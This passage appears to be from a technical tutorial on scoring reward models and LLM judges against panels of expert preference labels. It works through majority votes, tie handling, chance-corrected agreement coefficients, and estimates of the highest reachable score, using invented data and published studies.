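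Some tasks also need a single label. For example, a hospital may have to approve one of two reply templates, and the builders of a public test may want a fixed answer key. If the hospital will follow the majority of its specialists, the relevant score is agreement with that majority.

The panel's majority labels are less certain than they look. In the invented data, a second panel of five judging the same 100 pairs would reach a different majority on about 16 of them. Ten of these would be split pairs, and nearly all the rest would be contested.

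Even-sized panels also need a rule for ties. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair and could also call it a tie. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. Depending on the tie-breaking rule, the expert and crowd majorities named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs. When both groups were unanimous, so no rule was needed, they named opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs. Those pairs are probably easier than average, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum.

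Jha tested three language models as judges, and all three agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. A reward model trained on crowd labels could easily do the same, and its score on a test set that mixes crowd and expert labels would then be a poor measure of its agreement with the experts.

Experts can also settle a label by discussion, or call in a third person when two disagree, as Floro and colleagues did with their French court passages. Discussion can reveal that an expert misread something, which a vote would not. But it can also give the most senior or insistent expert more influence than the others, and it won't reconcile the differing clinical philosophies that Jafari and colleagues found among psychiatrists. The experts should record their own choices before they talk, so that the independent votes can be used to estimate disagreement and the discussed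 label can serve as an additional reference.

The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, estimates each expert's error rates and the correct labels together. The algorithm starts with a label for each pair, such as the majority vote. It estimates how often each expert disagrees with these labels, gives more weight to the experts who disagree less often, and works out new labels. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing. In the simplest version, an expert who is right with probability a gets a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). An expert who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the better expert outvotes two of the weaker ones but not three.

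This weighting makes sense when every pair has a right answer and the experts differ in skill. If a quarter of the experts share a settled minority view, the model will estimate a high error rate for them from their consistent dissent and reduce their weight. Resnick and colleagues regard both the majority vote and Dawid–Skene as imperfect substitutes for the truth, though better than a single label.

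An analyst who keeps each expert's label can compute all of these references later, except the one that requires discussion among the experts. The majority label alone isn't enough to recover the single-expert score or the vote share.

### Scoring against the vote share

Pairwise accuracy gives a model no credit for recognizing that experts are divided. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a judge on its estimate of the probability that a random member of the population prefers a given answer. A Bradley–Terry reward model already supplies this probability. For other reward models, the analyst first has to use separate pairs to fit a conversion from score gaps to probabilities.

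Let p be the model's probability for answer A and v the vote share of A. Two common measures of the distance between them are

squared error = (p − v)²

cross-entropy = −v ln p − (1 − v) ln(1 − p).

Lower is better for both, and both are lowest when p equals v. Some papers, such as *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026), sum the squared error over both answers, which doubles the figure for a pair.

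Two versions of the invented reward model make the same choices on every pair. The confident version always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9. The cautious version gives 0.9 on clear pairs, 0.7 on contested pairs and barely more than 0.5 on split pairs.

| Version | Score against one expert | Score against majority of five | Mean squared error | Mean cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
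| Confident | 76.7% | 82.5% | 0.066 | 0.617 |
| Cautious | 76.7% | 82.5% | 0.022 | 0.469 |

Neither accuracy score shows the difference. The split pairs are a fifth of the data but account for nearly half of the confident version's squared error, because that version predicts 0.9 where the vote share is 0.5. Cross-entropy penalizes extreme confidence more heavily than squared error does. A model that predicted 0.999 on a split pair would have a squared error of 0.25 and a cross-entropy of 3.45, about five times the 0.69 it would get for predicting 0.5. Even a perfect forecast has a cross-entropy of 0.407 on these 100 pairs, so a score above zero doesn't by itself indicate an error.

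Real models show the same pattern. Li and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, a language model used as a judge, before and after temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. Its agreement with the majority label stayed at 80.7%, while its squared error fell from 0.116 to 0.084. The vote shares came from ten judgments per pair by another language model playing randomly chosen personas, so the experiment doesn't measure how people disagree.

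Zhang and colleagues used human labels from MultiPref. On pairs where the annotators agreed on a winner, a public reward model called Skywork-Reward gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.84. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, it still gave 0.76. The researchers also trained their own Bradley–Terry models, which averaged 0.66 on the tied pairs after training on majority votes and 0.58 after training on every individual label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, suggests that majority labels produce overconfident models, though it didn't test reward models. The drop from 0.66 to 0.58 fits this. Training on individual labels also lowered confidence where annotators agreed, from 0.79 to 0.67, so it made the model less confident in general.

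Researchers don't agree on the best distance. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a shared competition on learning from disagreement, made cross-entropy its main measure because a true label might not exist. The next edition, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), dropped cross-entropy after other researchers found that it behaved counterintuitively. For some of its data, it used the Manhattan distance, which is twice the absolute difference between p and v when there are two possible answers.

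With a small panel, the absolute difference can reward a model for overstating its confidence. On a contested pair with a true vote share of 0.75, a single expert votes for the majority view three times out of four, so the model minimizes its expected distance from that vote by predicting 1.0. With five experts, the best prediction is 0.8 on that pair and 1.0 on a clear one, both higher than the true shares. Squared error and cross-entropy don't reward overconfidence, which makes them safer for a small panel.

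A panel of five gives only a rough estimate of each vote share. On average, the sampling error adds v(1 − v)/5 to the squared error on each pair, which is the same for every model and shrinks as the panel grows. Over the invented data it averages 0.026, so the measured error would be about 0.092 for the confident version and 0.048 for the cautious one. Cross-entropy has no such addition, because scoring against the panel's share gives the same result as scoring against each expert and averaging. Resnick and colleagues say the two calculations also match for squared error, but there they differ by the variance of the votes, which doesn't depend on the model and so leaves the ranking unchanged.

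## Accuracy on pairs and agreement corrected for chance

Squared error and cross-entropy require a probability from the model, but most checks against experts use only its choices. Pairwise accuracy over n pairs is

accuracy = (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ) / n,

where mᵢ is 1 for a match with the reference on pair i and 0 for a mismatch. The formula leaves open what to do when an expert calls a tie, when the model's two scores are almost equal, and when the panel has no clear majority. Each choice can move the result by several points while the model stays the same.

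### Ties

Suppose the five invented experts could declare a tie, and all of them did so on the 20 split pairs. The model's expected number of matches on the other 80 pairs is 66.7. Its expected accuracy is 66.7 / 80 = 83.4% if an analyst drops the ties, 76.7% if the analyst counts each tie as half a match, and 66.7% if the analyst counts each tie as a miss.

Counting a tie as half a match gives the same average score as the original data, in which the experts had to choose, if they chose at random between answers they considered equal. A model would then match their choices on those pairs half the time on average. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that people who can't declare a tie choose this way, but the assumption may fail if they lean toward the longer answer or the one they read first.

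Dropping ties mostly removes difficult comparisons. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that Chatbot Arena voters declared ties most often when two language models were closely matched. The median tie rate was 21.1% where the margin between the models was at most 0.1. The researchers dropped ties in their main analysis and described the result as a best case. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen judges agree on a random question. This can be computed with or without ties, so a reader needs to know which version a figure comes from.

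Experts also differ in how readily they call a tie. In one part of *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), one rater declared no ties and another declared 15 in 50 comparisons. If the analyst drops each rater's ties separately, the second rater's remaining pairs are easier for the model than the first's.

A tie can also count as a third outcome that the model has to match. This requires a rule for when the model's scores count as a tie, because they are rarely exactly equal. *ReFigBench* (2026) compared an automated judge of redrawn scientific figures with human annotators. The judge matched the human choice in 72.4% of 2,990 judgments with a clear preference. When ties counted as a third outcome, agreement fell to between 51% and 53%, whether the judge's scores had to be equal, within two points or within five points to count as a tie.

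In *LH-Bench* (2026), specialists called a tie in 13.1% of 275 comparisons, while a model grading on a three-point scale called ties far more often. A five-point scale cut the model's ties by about half, to 13.8%, but chance-corrected agreement rose only from 0.073 to 0.082. The model's extra ties therefore explain little of its disagreement with the specialists.

### Near-ties and contested pairs

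Some analysts drop pairs on which the model's two scores are close. On *ReFigBench*, the judge was right about half the time when its scores differed by less than two points and 87.0% of the time when they differed by more than ten. Dropping close pairs therefore raises accuracy and favors models that give close scores more often.

If the analyst drops every pair on which a model gives its preferred answer a probability below 0.6, the cautious version of the invented reward model loses the 20 split pairs, and its score against one expert rises to 83.4%. The confident version gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on every pair, so it loses none and stays at 76.7%. The analyst should fix the threshold before seeing the results and report how many pairs remain.

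Accuracy also needs a rule for exact ties between the model's scores. Many data sets list the preferred answer first. If the code counts a match whenever the first score is greater than or equal to the second, a broken model that gives every answer the same score will score 100%. Counting each tie as half a match gives that model 50%, the same as random guessing.

Dropping pairs on which the experts disagree produces the largest gains. The table below uses the majority vote of the five invented experts as the reference. Its last column shows how a sixth expert from the same population would score on the same pairs.

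| Pairs kept | Expected number | Model's score | Sixth expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| At least four of five experts agree | 76 | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| All five experts agree | 47 | 93.8% | 90.7% |

The model's score rises by more than 11 points, but so does the sixth expert's, because the filter removed most of the disagreement. Of the 47 unanimous pairs, about 39 are clear, seven are contested and one is a split pair on which five experts happened to vote alike. A developer could reasonably use this set to check whether the model makes blunders on easy questions. The 93.8% does not cover the other 53 pairs, where specialist judgment is most in doubt.

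With a small panel, the filter can discard many pairs, such as the half of MultiPref pairs on which the two experts disagreed.

### Subtracting the agreement that chance would give

A coin toss matches an expert on 50% of two-way choices, but on only a third of choices among three equally common outcomes. Chance-corrected agreement puts such figures on one scale. If Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

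coefficient = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ).

The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. For a panel, Aₒ is the average agreement between two of its members. If four of five experts choose A, six of the ten pairs of experts agree, so the answer pair contributes 0.6. A three-to-two vote contributes 0.4.

The common coefficients differ in how they estimate Aₑ. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 70. One labels 40 utterances as statements and the other labels 30, so the pooled share of statements is 35%. The table applies each formula to these counts.

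| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Result | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own shares: 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.540 | 0.348 | Two raters |
| Fleiss' kappa | Pooled shares: 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 | 0.341 | Several raters, same number of labels on every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled shares, adjusted for sample size: 0.543 | 0.344 | Missing labels, graded preferences |
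| Gwet's AC1 | 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455 | 0.450 | One label much more common than the other |

Cohen's kappa suits comparing the reward model with one expert or with a single set of reference labels. The evaluation of *DyCoRM* (2026), a reward model for generated images, uses kappa this way, with three possible outcomes per comparison. For agreement within the panel, Artstein and Poesio recommend a coefficient with pooled shares, such as Fleiss' kappa or alpha. They argue that the aim is to learn what other experts from the same population would say, so differences in experts' labeling habits should count as disagreement. Cohen's kappa partly offsets those differences through its chance correction. In practice the two approaches give similar results, and the difference between them shrinks as the panel grows.

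Alpha is the most flexible of the four. It is usually written as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's guide, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), covers any number of observers and missing data. An expert who finished only 60 of the 100 pairs still contributes on those 60, whereas Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every pair, so the analyst would have to discard some. No coefficient can correct for why labels are missing, so if experts skip the pairs they find hardest, agreement on the rest will look too high.

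For graded preferences, the analyst chooses a distance for each kind of disagreement. "A is much better" is then closer to "A is slightly better" than to "B is much better", and a tie can sit halfway between a win for A and a win for B. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances produce different values of alpha from the same labels. Weighted kappa handles graded disagreement in the same way for two raters.

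Even for two raters with complete labels, alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ, as in the example above (0.344 and 0.348), although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, calls them mathematically equivalent in that case. Alpha is closest to the pooled version of kappa, and the difference between those two shrinks as the number of items grows.

AC1 instead assumes that raters guess on only some items, so only those items can contain accidental agreement (Gwet, 2008, *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*). When at least one of two raters guesses between two labels, they agree half the time. Gwet approximates the probability of a guess by 4p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of one label. This is 1 when both labels are equally common and falls toward 0 as one label becomes more common. Multiplying by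 one half gives the chance term, 2p(1 − p). The approximation is convenient but debatable, since raters may use one label nearly all the time out of habit rather than certainty.

### Kappa in the invented data

In the invented data, each pair shows its two answers in random order, and the label records whether the expert preferred the left or the right answer. Each label then occurs about half the time, whatever the experts think, and chance agreement is 0.5. All four coefficients reduce to 2Aₒ − 1, apart from alpha's small adjustment for sample size. Two experts agree on 74.0% of pairs, so

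kappa between experts = (0.740 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.48,

kappa between the model and an expert = (0.767 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.53.

Correcting for chance doesn't remove the effect of disagreement among experts. The 80.0% ceiling against single experts becomes a kappa of 0.60, so no model can be expected to reach 1. Because the formula only rescales accuracy, it doesn't change the order of any two models or make a small lead more certain. The model's lead of 2.7 percentage points becomes 0.054 in kappa, and the standard deviation of its score against one expert also doubles, from 3.6 percentage points to 0.07.

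The order of the answers in each pair has to be randomized before calculating Cohen's kappa. If a file always lists the preferred answer first, the reference label is "first" on every pair, and a model that is right on 76.7% of them chooses "first" 76.7% of the time. Expected agreement is then 1 × 0.767, the same as observed agreement, so the file's layout makes kappa 0. The documentation for *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating question-answering systems, notes that kappa is 0 whenever one rater uses a single category and the other uses both.

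### What the labels stand for

Sometimes a kappa of 0 is informative. Suppose the two answers in each pair come from two systems, X and Y, and an expert prefers X's answer on 80 of 100 pairs. A model that always picks X has an accuracy of 0.80. If the labels record the random position of the preferred answer, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.60. If the labels record which system wrote that answer, the model picks X every time and the expert picks X 80% of the time, so chance agreement is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8 and kappa is 0.

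A second model picks X on 80 pairs, correctly on 70 of them, and picks Y on 20 pairs, correctly on 10. Its accuracy is also 0.80, but it picks Y on half of the pairs where Y's answer is better.

| Measure | Always picks X | Sometimes picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa, labels by position | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa, labels by system | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| AC1, labels by system | 0.76 | 0.71 |

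Labels by position test whether the model finds the preferred answer more often than a coin flip would. With labels by system, the test is whether it can distinguish the pairs where Y is better from those where X is better, beyond knowing that X usually wins. AC1 with labels by system ranks the two models in the wrong order for this second purpose. Its chance term is smaller when one label dominates, so it gives the higher value to a model that never needs to read the answers.

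The relevant test depends on how the developer will use the reward model. A model that always picks X gives the right result when the developer wants to know whether X or Y is the better system overall, but it can't select the best of several drafts from one system because it has no way to tell them apart. A crowd-trained model can take a similar shortcut when comparing one system's drafts, such as always preferring the longer answer. The analyst can check for this by labeling each choice as "longer" or "shorter" and computing Cohen's kappa again. If kappa drops from 0.53 to nearly 0, the model has learned little beyond length.

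The model may still be good if experts prefer longer answers for sound reasons, but its accuracy would not carry over to a test set in which the two answers in each pair are equally long.

### High agreement with a low kappa

The system example is a case of the prevalence paradox, in which raters agree on nearly everything but kappa is close to zero because one label is much more common than the other. In an example from Gwet, two raters decide whether a trait is present in each of 125 people. They both say yes for 118 people and disagree about the other seven, so they agree 94.4% of the time. Chance agreement with pooled shares is 94.6%, so the coefficient is −0.03. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

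Gwet regards the negative value as a failure of the statistic, since the raters plainly agree. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, an article on the paradox, agrees and recommends AC1 or a similar measure once one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases. Artstein and Poesio defend the low value because they take reliability to mean the ability to tell the categories apart, and two raters who say yes almost automatically will agree on nearly everything without showing that ability. When one label is rare and the raters use it equally often, kappa is roughly the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. In Gwet's example the raters never agreed on a "no", so the data contain no evidence that they can recognize one.

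The numbers are consistent with both positions, so it helps to report raw agreement next to the coefficient. Kappa is more useful than AC1 when the concern is that a reward model relies on a shortcut.

The invented data also show the paradox. On the 50 clear pairs, two experts agree 90.5% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.81 when answers are labeled by position. If system X had written the majority answer on all 50, labeling by system would give a chance agreement of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and a kappa of 0, even though the experts' judgments are the same. A kappa of 0 here means that, on these pairs, one expert's vote for Y doesn't make another expert's vote for Y any more likely.

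Random answer order prevents the paradox because neither position can dominate. The paradox can reappear with yes-or-no criteria, which many expert panels also fill in. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators judged responses complete only 11.8% of the time. Kappa on those answers was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, which together imply raw agreement of about 88%. When annotators in the same study picked the better response, Fleiss' kappa was nearly the same, at 0.421, but raw agreement was about 16 points lower, at 72.1%.

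### Cut-offs for acceptable agreement

Researchers often compare these coefficients with two fixed numbers, 0.80 for good reliability and 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace them to Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts for research. He offered the lower number very cautiously and later treated 0.80 as the minimum for serious work. Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale by Landis and Koch (1977), on which values above 0.4 count as moderate. *Empathic Conversations* (2022) notes that Krippendorff's numbers remain popular despite repeated advice that they don't suit every study, probably because people want a simple rule.

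The usual thresholds for alpha, 0.80 and 0.667, suit preference tasks poorly. Content analysts typically have one person code most of the texts, and they test on a sample whether another person following the same instructions would produce the same codes. If alpha is low, they improve the instructions, but better instructions won't remove a considered difference of opinion between specialists. With random answer order, an alpha of 0.80 requires two experts to agree on 90% of pairs. If every pair has the same vote share for the majority answer, that share must be about 0.95, and even an alpha of 0.667 requires about 0.91. A test set that met either threshold would contain hardly any contested pairs.

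Agreement in published preference data is usually well short of perfect. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* reports that kappa for ranking machine translations is typically around 0.3, and *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.25 for choices between two answers.

A single cut-off also treats very different data sets alike. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) shows two data sets that have the same alpha of 0.33 but clearly different patterns of disagreement, which is possible because alpha compares one average with another. The two spreads in the first section, which both have a kappa of 0.48, are a simpler case. Cut-offs don't transfer between coefficients either. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying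 the Landis and Koch scale to AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, the same diagnoses by one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on that scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial".

Agreement between individual annotators also does not measure the reliability of a panel. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports an alpha of 0.571 for one annotator's grade, which is below Krippendorff's lower limit, and a reliability of 0.802 on a related scale for the panel's average grade.

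Dropping the cut-offs altogether would go too far, because some agreement is necessary. If experts agreed only as often as chance, every model would be expected to score 50% against a single expert, and any differences between models would be due to luck. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can replace a human annotator, and advises using it only when human agreement is at least 0.2. It argues that agreement clearly above chance shows a shared, if noisy, signal even in subjective tasks. With random answer order, 0.2 means that two experts agree on 60% of pairs. The best possible model would then match a single expert on 60% to 72% of pairs, depending on how the disagreement is spread, which leaves some room to tell good models from bad ones.

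The 0.2 cutoff is also a convention, since the "fair" band begins there on the Landis and Koch scale. Agreement above it doesn't prove that the shared signal is right, because observers may share a prejudice, as Artstein and Poesio point out.

Estimates near any floor need a confidence interval. For the invented panel, resampling the 100 pairs would give a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points for inter-expert agreement, or 0.05 on the kappa scale, if each expert's votes on different pairs are independent. The 95% interval around the kappa of 0.48 would then run from about 0.38 to 0.58. The whole interval is above 0.2, the floor that Omar and colleagues advise, and below 0.667, the lower of Krippendorff's two cut-offs.

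## Estimating the highest score any model could reach

The 80.0% ceiling for the invented data is calculated from the vote shares, which are known only because the data are invented. An analyst with a real panel has only a few votes on each pair and has to estimate the ceiling from them. With three or five experts, the obvious estimate is several points too high.

### From vote shares to a ceiling

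On a pair where answer A has the vote share p, a model can match a randomly drawn expert with probability at most max(p, 1 − p), the larger of the two answers' vote shares. The ceiling against a random expert is the average over all pairs:

c = mean of max(p, 1 − p).

For the invented data this gives

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.800.

A model can reach the ceiling without knowing any vote share. It only has to find the more popular answer each time.

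Another reference has another ceiling. For the majority of five experts, the analyst replaces p with the probability that the panel's majority prefers A. On the answer that most experts favor, that probability is 0.999 for a clear pair, 0.896 for a contested pair and 0.5 for a split pair, so the ceiling is

0.5 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.868.

The model's score of 82.5% against the majority of five should be compared with the 86.8% ceiling. Comparing it with the 80.0% ceiling would make it look as if the model had exceeded its limit.

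The ceiling also limits how often the experts can be right. If every pair has a right answer, even one nobody can check, then the right answers are one possible set of choices, and no set of choices can match a random expert on more than 80.0% of pairs. So the invented experts are right at most 80.0% of the time on average.

### What agreement says about the ceiling

The agreement between two experts is the average of p² + (1 − p)². To compare it with the ceiling, let m be the experts' margin on a pair, the difference between the shares preferring each answer. It is 0.9 on a clear pair, 0.5 on a contested pair and 0 on a split pair. A little algebra turns max(p, 1 − p) into (1 + m)/2 and p² + (1 − p)² into (1 + m²)/2. Averaging over pairs,

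c = (1 + mean of m) / 2

a = (1 + mean of m²) / 2,

where a is inter-expert agreement. In the invented data the mean of m is 0.60 and the mean of m² is 0.48, which give the familiar 80.0% and 74.0%.

Since m lies between 0 and 1, m² is never larger than m, so agreement never exceeds the ceiling. Agreement equals the ceiling only if, on each pair, the experts are either unanimous or evenly divided.

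The upper limit comes from the fact that the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The mean of m² is 2a − 1, so the mean of m is at most √(2a − 1), and

c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 74.0% (a = 0.740) is compatible with any ceiling from 74.0% to 84.6%. The ceiling reaches 84.6% only when the margin is the same on every pair.

When answers are in random order, the experts' kappa is the mean of m² and the ceiling's kappa is the mean of m. The ceiling's kappa can therefore be at most the square root of the experts' kappa, which here is √0.48 = 0.69. Its actual value is 0.60.

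Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved an equivalent result in 1967 for the nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar known case. With unlimited data the neighbor is practically identical to the new case, so the copied label is like a second expert's opinion on the same pair. The classifier's error rate is therefore the rate at which two experts disagree, 1 − a. Cover and Hart showed that, with two possible labels, this rate is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error rate any classifier could have. In the invented data R is 20%, so disagreement can be at most 32%, and it is 26%. Solving their inequality for R gives the limit above.

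Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derived an upper limit on annotators' average accuracy when the right answers are unknown. The limit is the square root of their average agreement, provided that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. For the invented experts, it is √0.740, or 86.0%. This is looser than 84.6%, but it holds for any number of possible labels.

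### The belief that agreement is the limit

Many researchers have treated inter-annotator agreement as the ceiling. Richie and colleagues found this claim in papers in prominent medical and scientific journals, and in lectures at the universities of Pittsburgh and Edinburgh. They also found it in slides by Dan Jurafsky and James Martin, who wrote a well-known textbook on language processing, and in an online article by the researcher Sebastian Ruder. They cited an earlier literature search that had found no evidence for the claim, and had found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than inter-annotator agreement.

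This belief has affected which tests researchers use. In 2015 Felix Hill and two colleagues noted that models had reached the level of human agreement on existing tests of word similarity. They took this to mean that the tests could no longer measure improvement, and collected a new one. If agreement isn't the limit, the old tests could still have distinguished better models from worse ones.

Richie and colleagues tested the claim by simulation. Two artificial annotators judged items with a single numerical feature x, each saying yes with probability 1/(1 + e^−x). Both labeled the same 100 test items, and each labeled half of 1,000 training items, from which a simple statistical model learned to predict the labels. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with an annotator averaged about 0.35. On F1, which penalizes both false alarms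 and missed cases, the model reached 0.67 and the annotators 0.58.

By the formula for c, the best possible kappa is about 0.35 if x follows a standard normal distribution, as it did here. The model had therefore reached the true ceiling. Its kappa was more than twice the annotators' own agreement because each annotator sometimes gave the less likely answer by chance, while the model had averaged over many such labels and always gave the likelier one.

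A second set of simulations made the task harder for the model. The annotators could have different thresholds for saying yes, be more consistent, and use a second feature that the model never saw. In half of the settings, the model's own choices were random too. The model still beat the agreement between annotators in 46 of the 54 settings. In all eight exceptions the annotators used the second feature, and in seven of them the model also chose randomly. Differences between the annotators helped the model, because it learned a compromise closer to each of them than they were to each other.

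Richie and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations are very simple. The simulations are enough to refute the claim that expert agreement is always the limit, but they can't show how often a real reward model will exceed it. That depends on how much of what the experts notice the model can detect. The researchers suspect that this belief lasted because older models missed so much that they usually did fall short of expert agreement, and because it made those models look better than they were.

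Expert agreement and the highest reachable score tend to rise together, which may be one reason people confuse them. In the first set of simulations, their correlation was 0.48. A developer can reasonably expect low scores on a test where the experts hardly agree.

The best-known data in favor of the claim also contain exceptions. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* found that its Polish classifier stopped improving after about 150,000 labeled tweets, with an alpha of 0.536, compared with 0.571 between annotators. It concluded that further labeling isn't worthwhile once a classifier comes this close to annotator agreement. But the Bulgarian classifier's alpha, 0.378, was slightly above the annotators' 0.367, and the Polish and Slovenian classifiers passed the annotators on F1. The researchers set the Bulgarian case aside because they considered agreement below 0.4 a poor guide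 to a task's difficulty. The plateau may also reflect the limits of the classifier, which was fairly simple, rather than the limits of the labels.

### A lower and an upper estimate

The noise ceiling comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to judge models of brain activity. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) used brain scans of people looking at pictures to build a table for each person, showing how much the brain's responses to each pair of pictures differed. A model predicts such a table, and its score is its average correlation with each person's table. They defined the noise ceiling as the expected score of the true model, given the noise in the data.

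Nobody knows the true model, so its score is estimated in two ways. The upper estimate comes from correlating each person's table with the average of everyone's tables. It is too high because the average includes that person's noise. The lower estimate leaves that person's table out of the average. It is too low because an average of a few noisy tables predicts the person's table less well than the true model would. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2023) describes the upper estimate as testing a very flexible model on the data used to fit it, and the lower estimate as testing it on new data.

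With answer pairs, the majority vote replaces the average table. For the lower estimate, the analyst scores each of the five experts against the majority of the other four, counting a two-to-two tie as half a match. For the upper estimate, the analyst scores each expert against the majority of all five. The table shows the average value of each estimate for the invented data at different panel sizes.

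| Experts on the panel | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 77.3% | 84.6% |
| 7 | 78.4% | 83.6% |
| 15 | 79.6% | 82.1% |

The true ceiling of 80.0% lies between the two estimates in every row. The upper estimate for five experts (84.58%) matches the earlier limit (84.64%) only because both round to 84.6%. The earlier limit is calculated from the agreement rate and applies to the whole expert population. The upper estimate is the best score any set of choices could get against these five experts, and would be different for another panel.

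Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one falls short of the ceiling. If the best model reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is low, they recommend collecting better data, because any remaining faults can't be detected with the current data. For preference labels, this usually means adding experts or asking clearer questions. Adding experts will narrow the gap between the two estimates, which comes from the small sample, but it won't raise the ceiling against a single expert, because the experts will still disagree.

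### Why small panels mislead

Suppose three experts judge a pair on which the profession is evenly divided. A quarter of the time they all vote the same way, so the observed majority share is 1. Otherwise they split two to one, and the share is 2/3. The average is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75,

although the true value is 0.50. The larger side of a small sample looks larger than it really is because chance decides which side is larger and the analyst then counts that side.

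With three experts, the observed majority share on any response pair is exactly halfway between 1 and the share of expert pairs that agree. If the vote is unanimous, all three expert pairs agree and the majority share is 1. If it splits two to one, one expert pair in three agrees and the majority share is 2/3. When overall agreement is 74.0%, the average majority share is therefore 87.0%, however the disagreement is spread across response pairs. If the wider pool of experts were either unanimous or evenly divided on each response pair, the true ceiling would be 74.0%. If the pool split by the same margin on every response pair, the true ceiling would be 84.6%, but the average majority share would still be 87.0%.

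A ceiling that is too high makes a good model seem to have more room to improve than it does. The lower estimate is too low, so it can make a model that could still improve seem to have reached or even exceeded the highest possible score.

### Better estimates from few votes

The simplest remedy is to split the panel into two groups, let one choose the answers and score those choices against the other group's votes, so that no expert's vote counts on both sides. With five experts, scoring the majority vote of three against each of the other two gives 77.3% on average, the same as the lower estimate. Splitting the panel removes the upward error but leaves the downward one, because three experts sometimes miss the majority view.

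A second remedy is to count agreement over pairs of different experts. This estimate is correct on average for a panel of any size. Squaring the observed vote shares overstates agreement because it also compares each expert with herself. With five experts, this raises the figure from 74.0% to 79.2%. Putting the unbiased figure into the formulas above gives a range from 74.0% to 84.6%.

Panels of four or more experts give a narrower range for the ceiling. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and m is the expected vote on a pair, then the product of two different experts' votes on that pair averages m², and the product of four different experts' votes averages m⁴. Across all pairs in the invented data, these products average 0.48 and about 0.347, which puts the ceiling between 78.2% and 82.7%. Vote counts from a panel of five can't narrow this range further, even with unlimited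 pairs, because different distributions of vote shares can produce the same counts. Getting a single number requires an assumption about that distribution.

With empirical Bayes, the analyst first uses all the pairs to estimate how vote shares are distributed, then uses that distribution to correct the estimate for each pair. The example below applies this correction to the invented data, assuming the analyst knows the three groups and their sizes but not which group each pair belongs to.

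| Votes of five experts | Expected number of pairs | Observed majority share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 47 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 to 1 | 29 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 3 to 2 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The correction lowers the majority share for a unanimous vote, because such a vote probably comes from a clear pair but may come from a contested or even a split one. It raises the share for a three-to-two vote, because many of those pairs are contested, with a true share of 0.75. The corrected shares average 0.80, the true ceiling.

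A real analyst doesn't know the groups and has to assume a shape for the distribution. The beta distribution, a flexible curve for proportions, is a common choice. It gives a ceiling of 81.0% when fitted to the invented experts' agreement rate with neither answer position favored. The error is only one point, but this curve happens to resemble the invented data and would do worse on a data set made up only of unanimous and evenly divided pairs.

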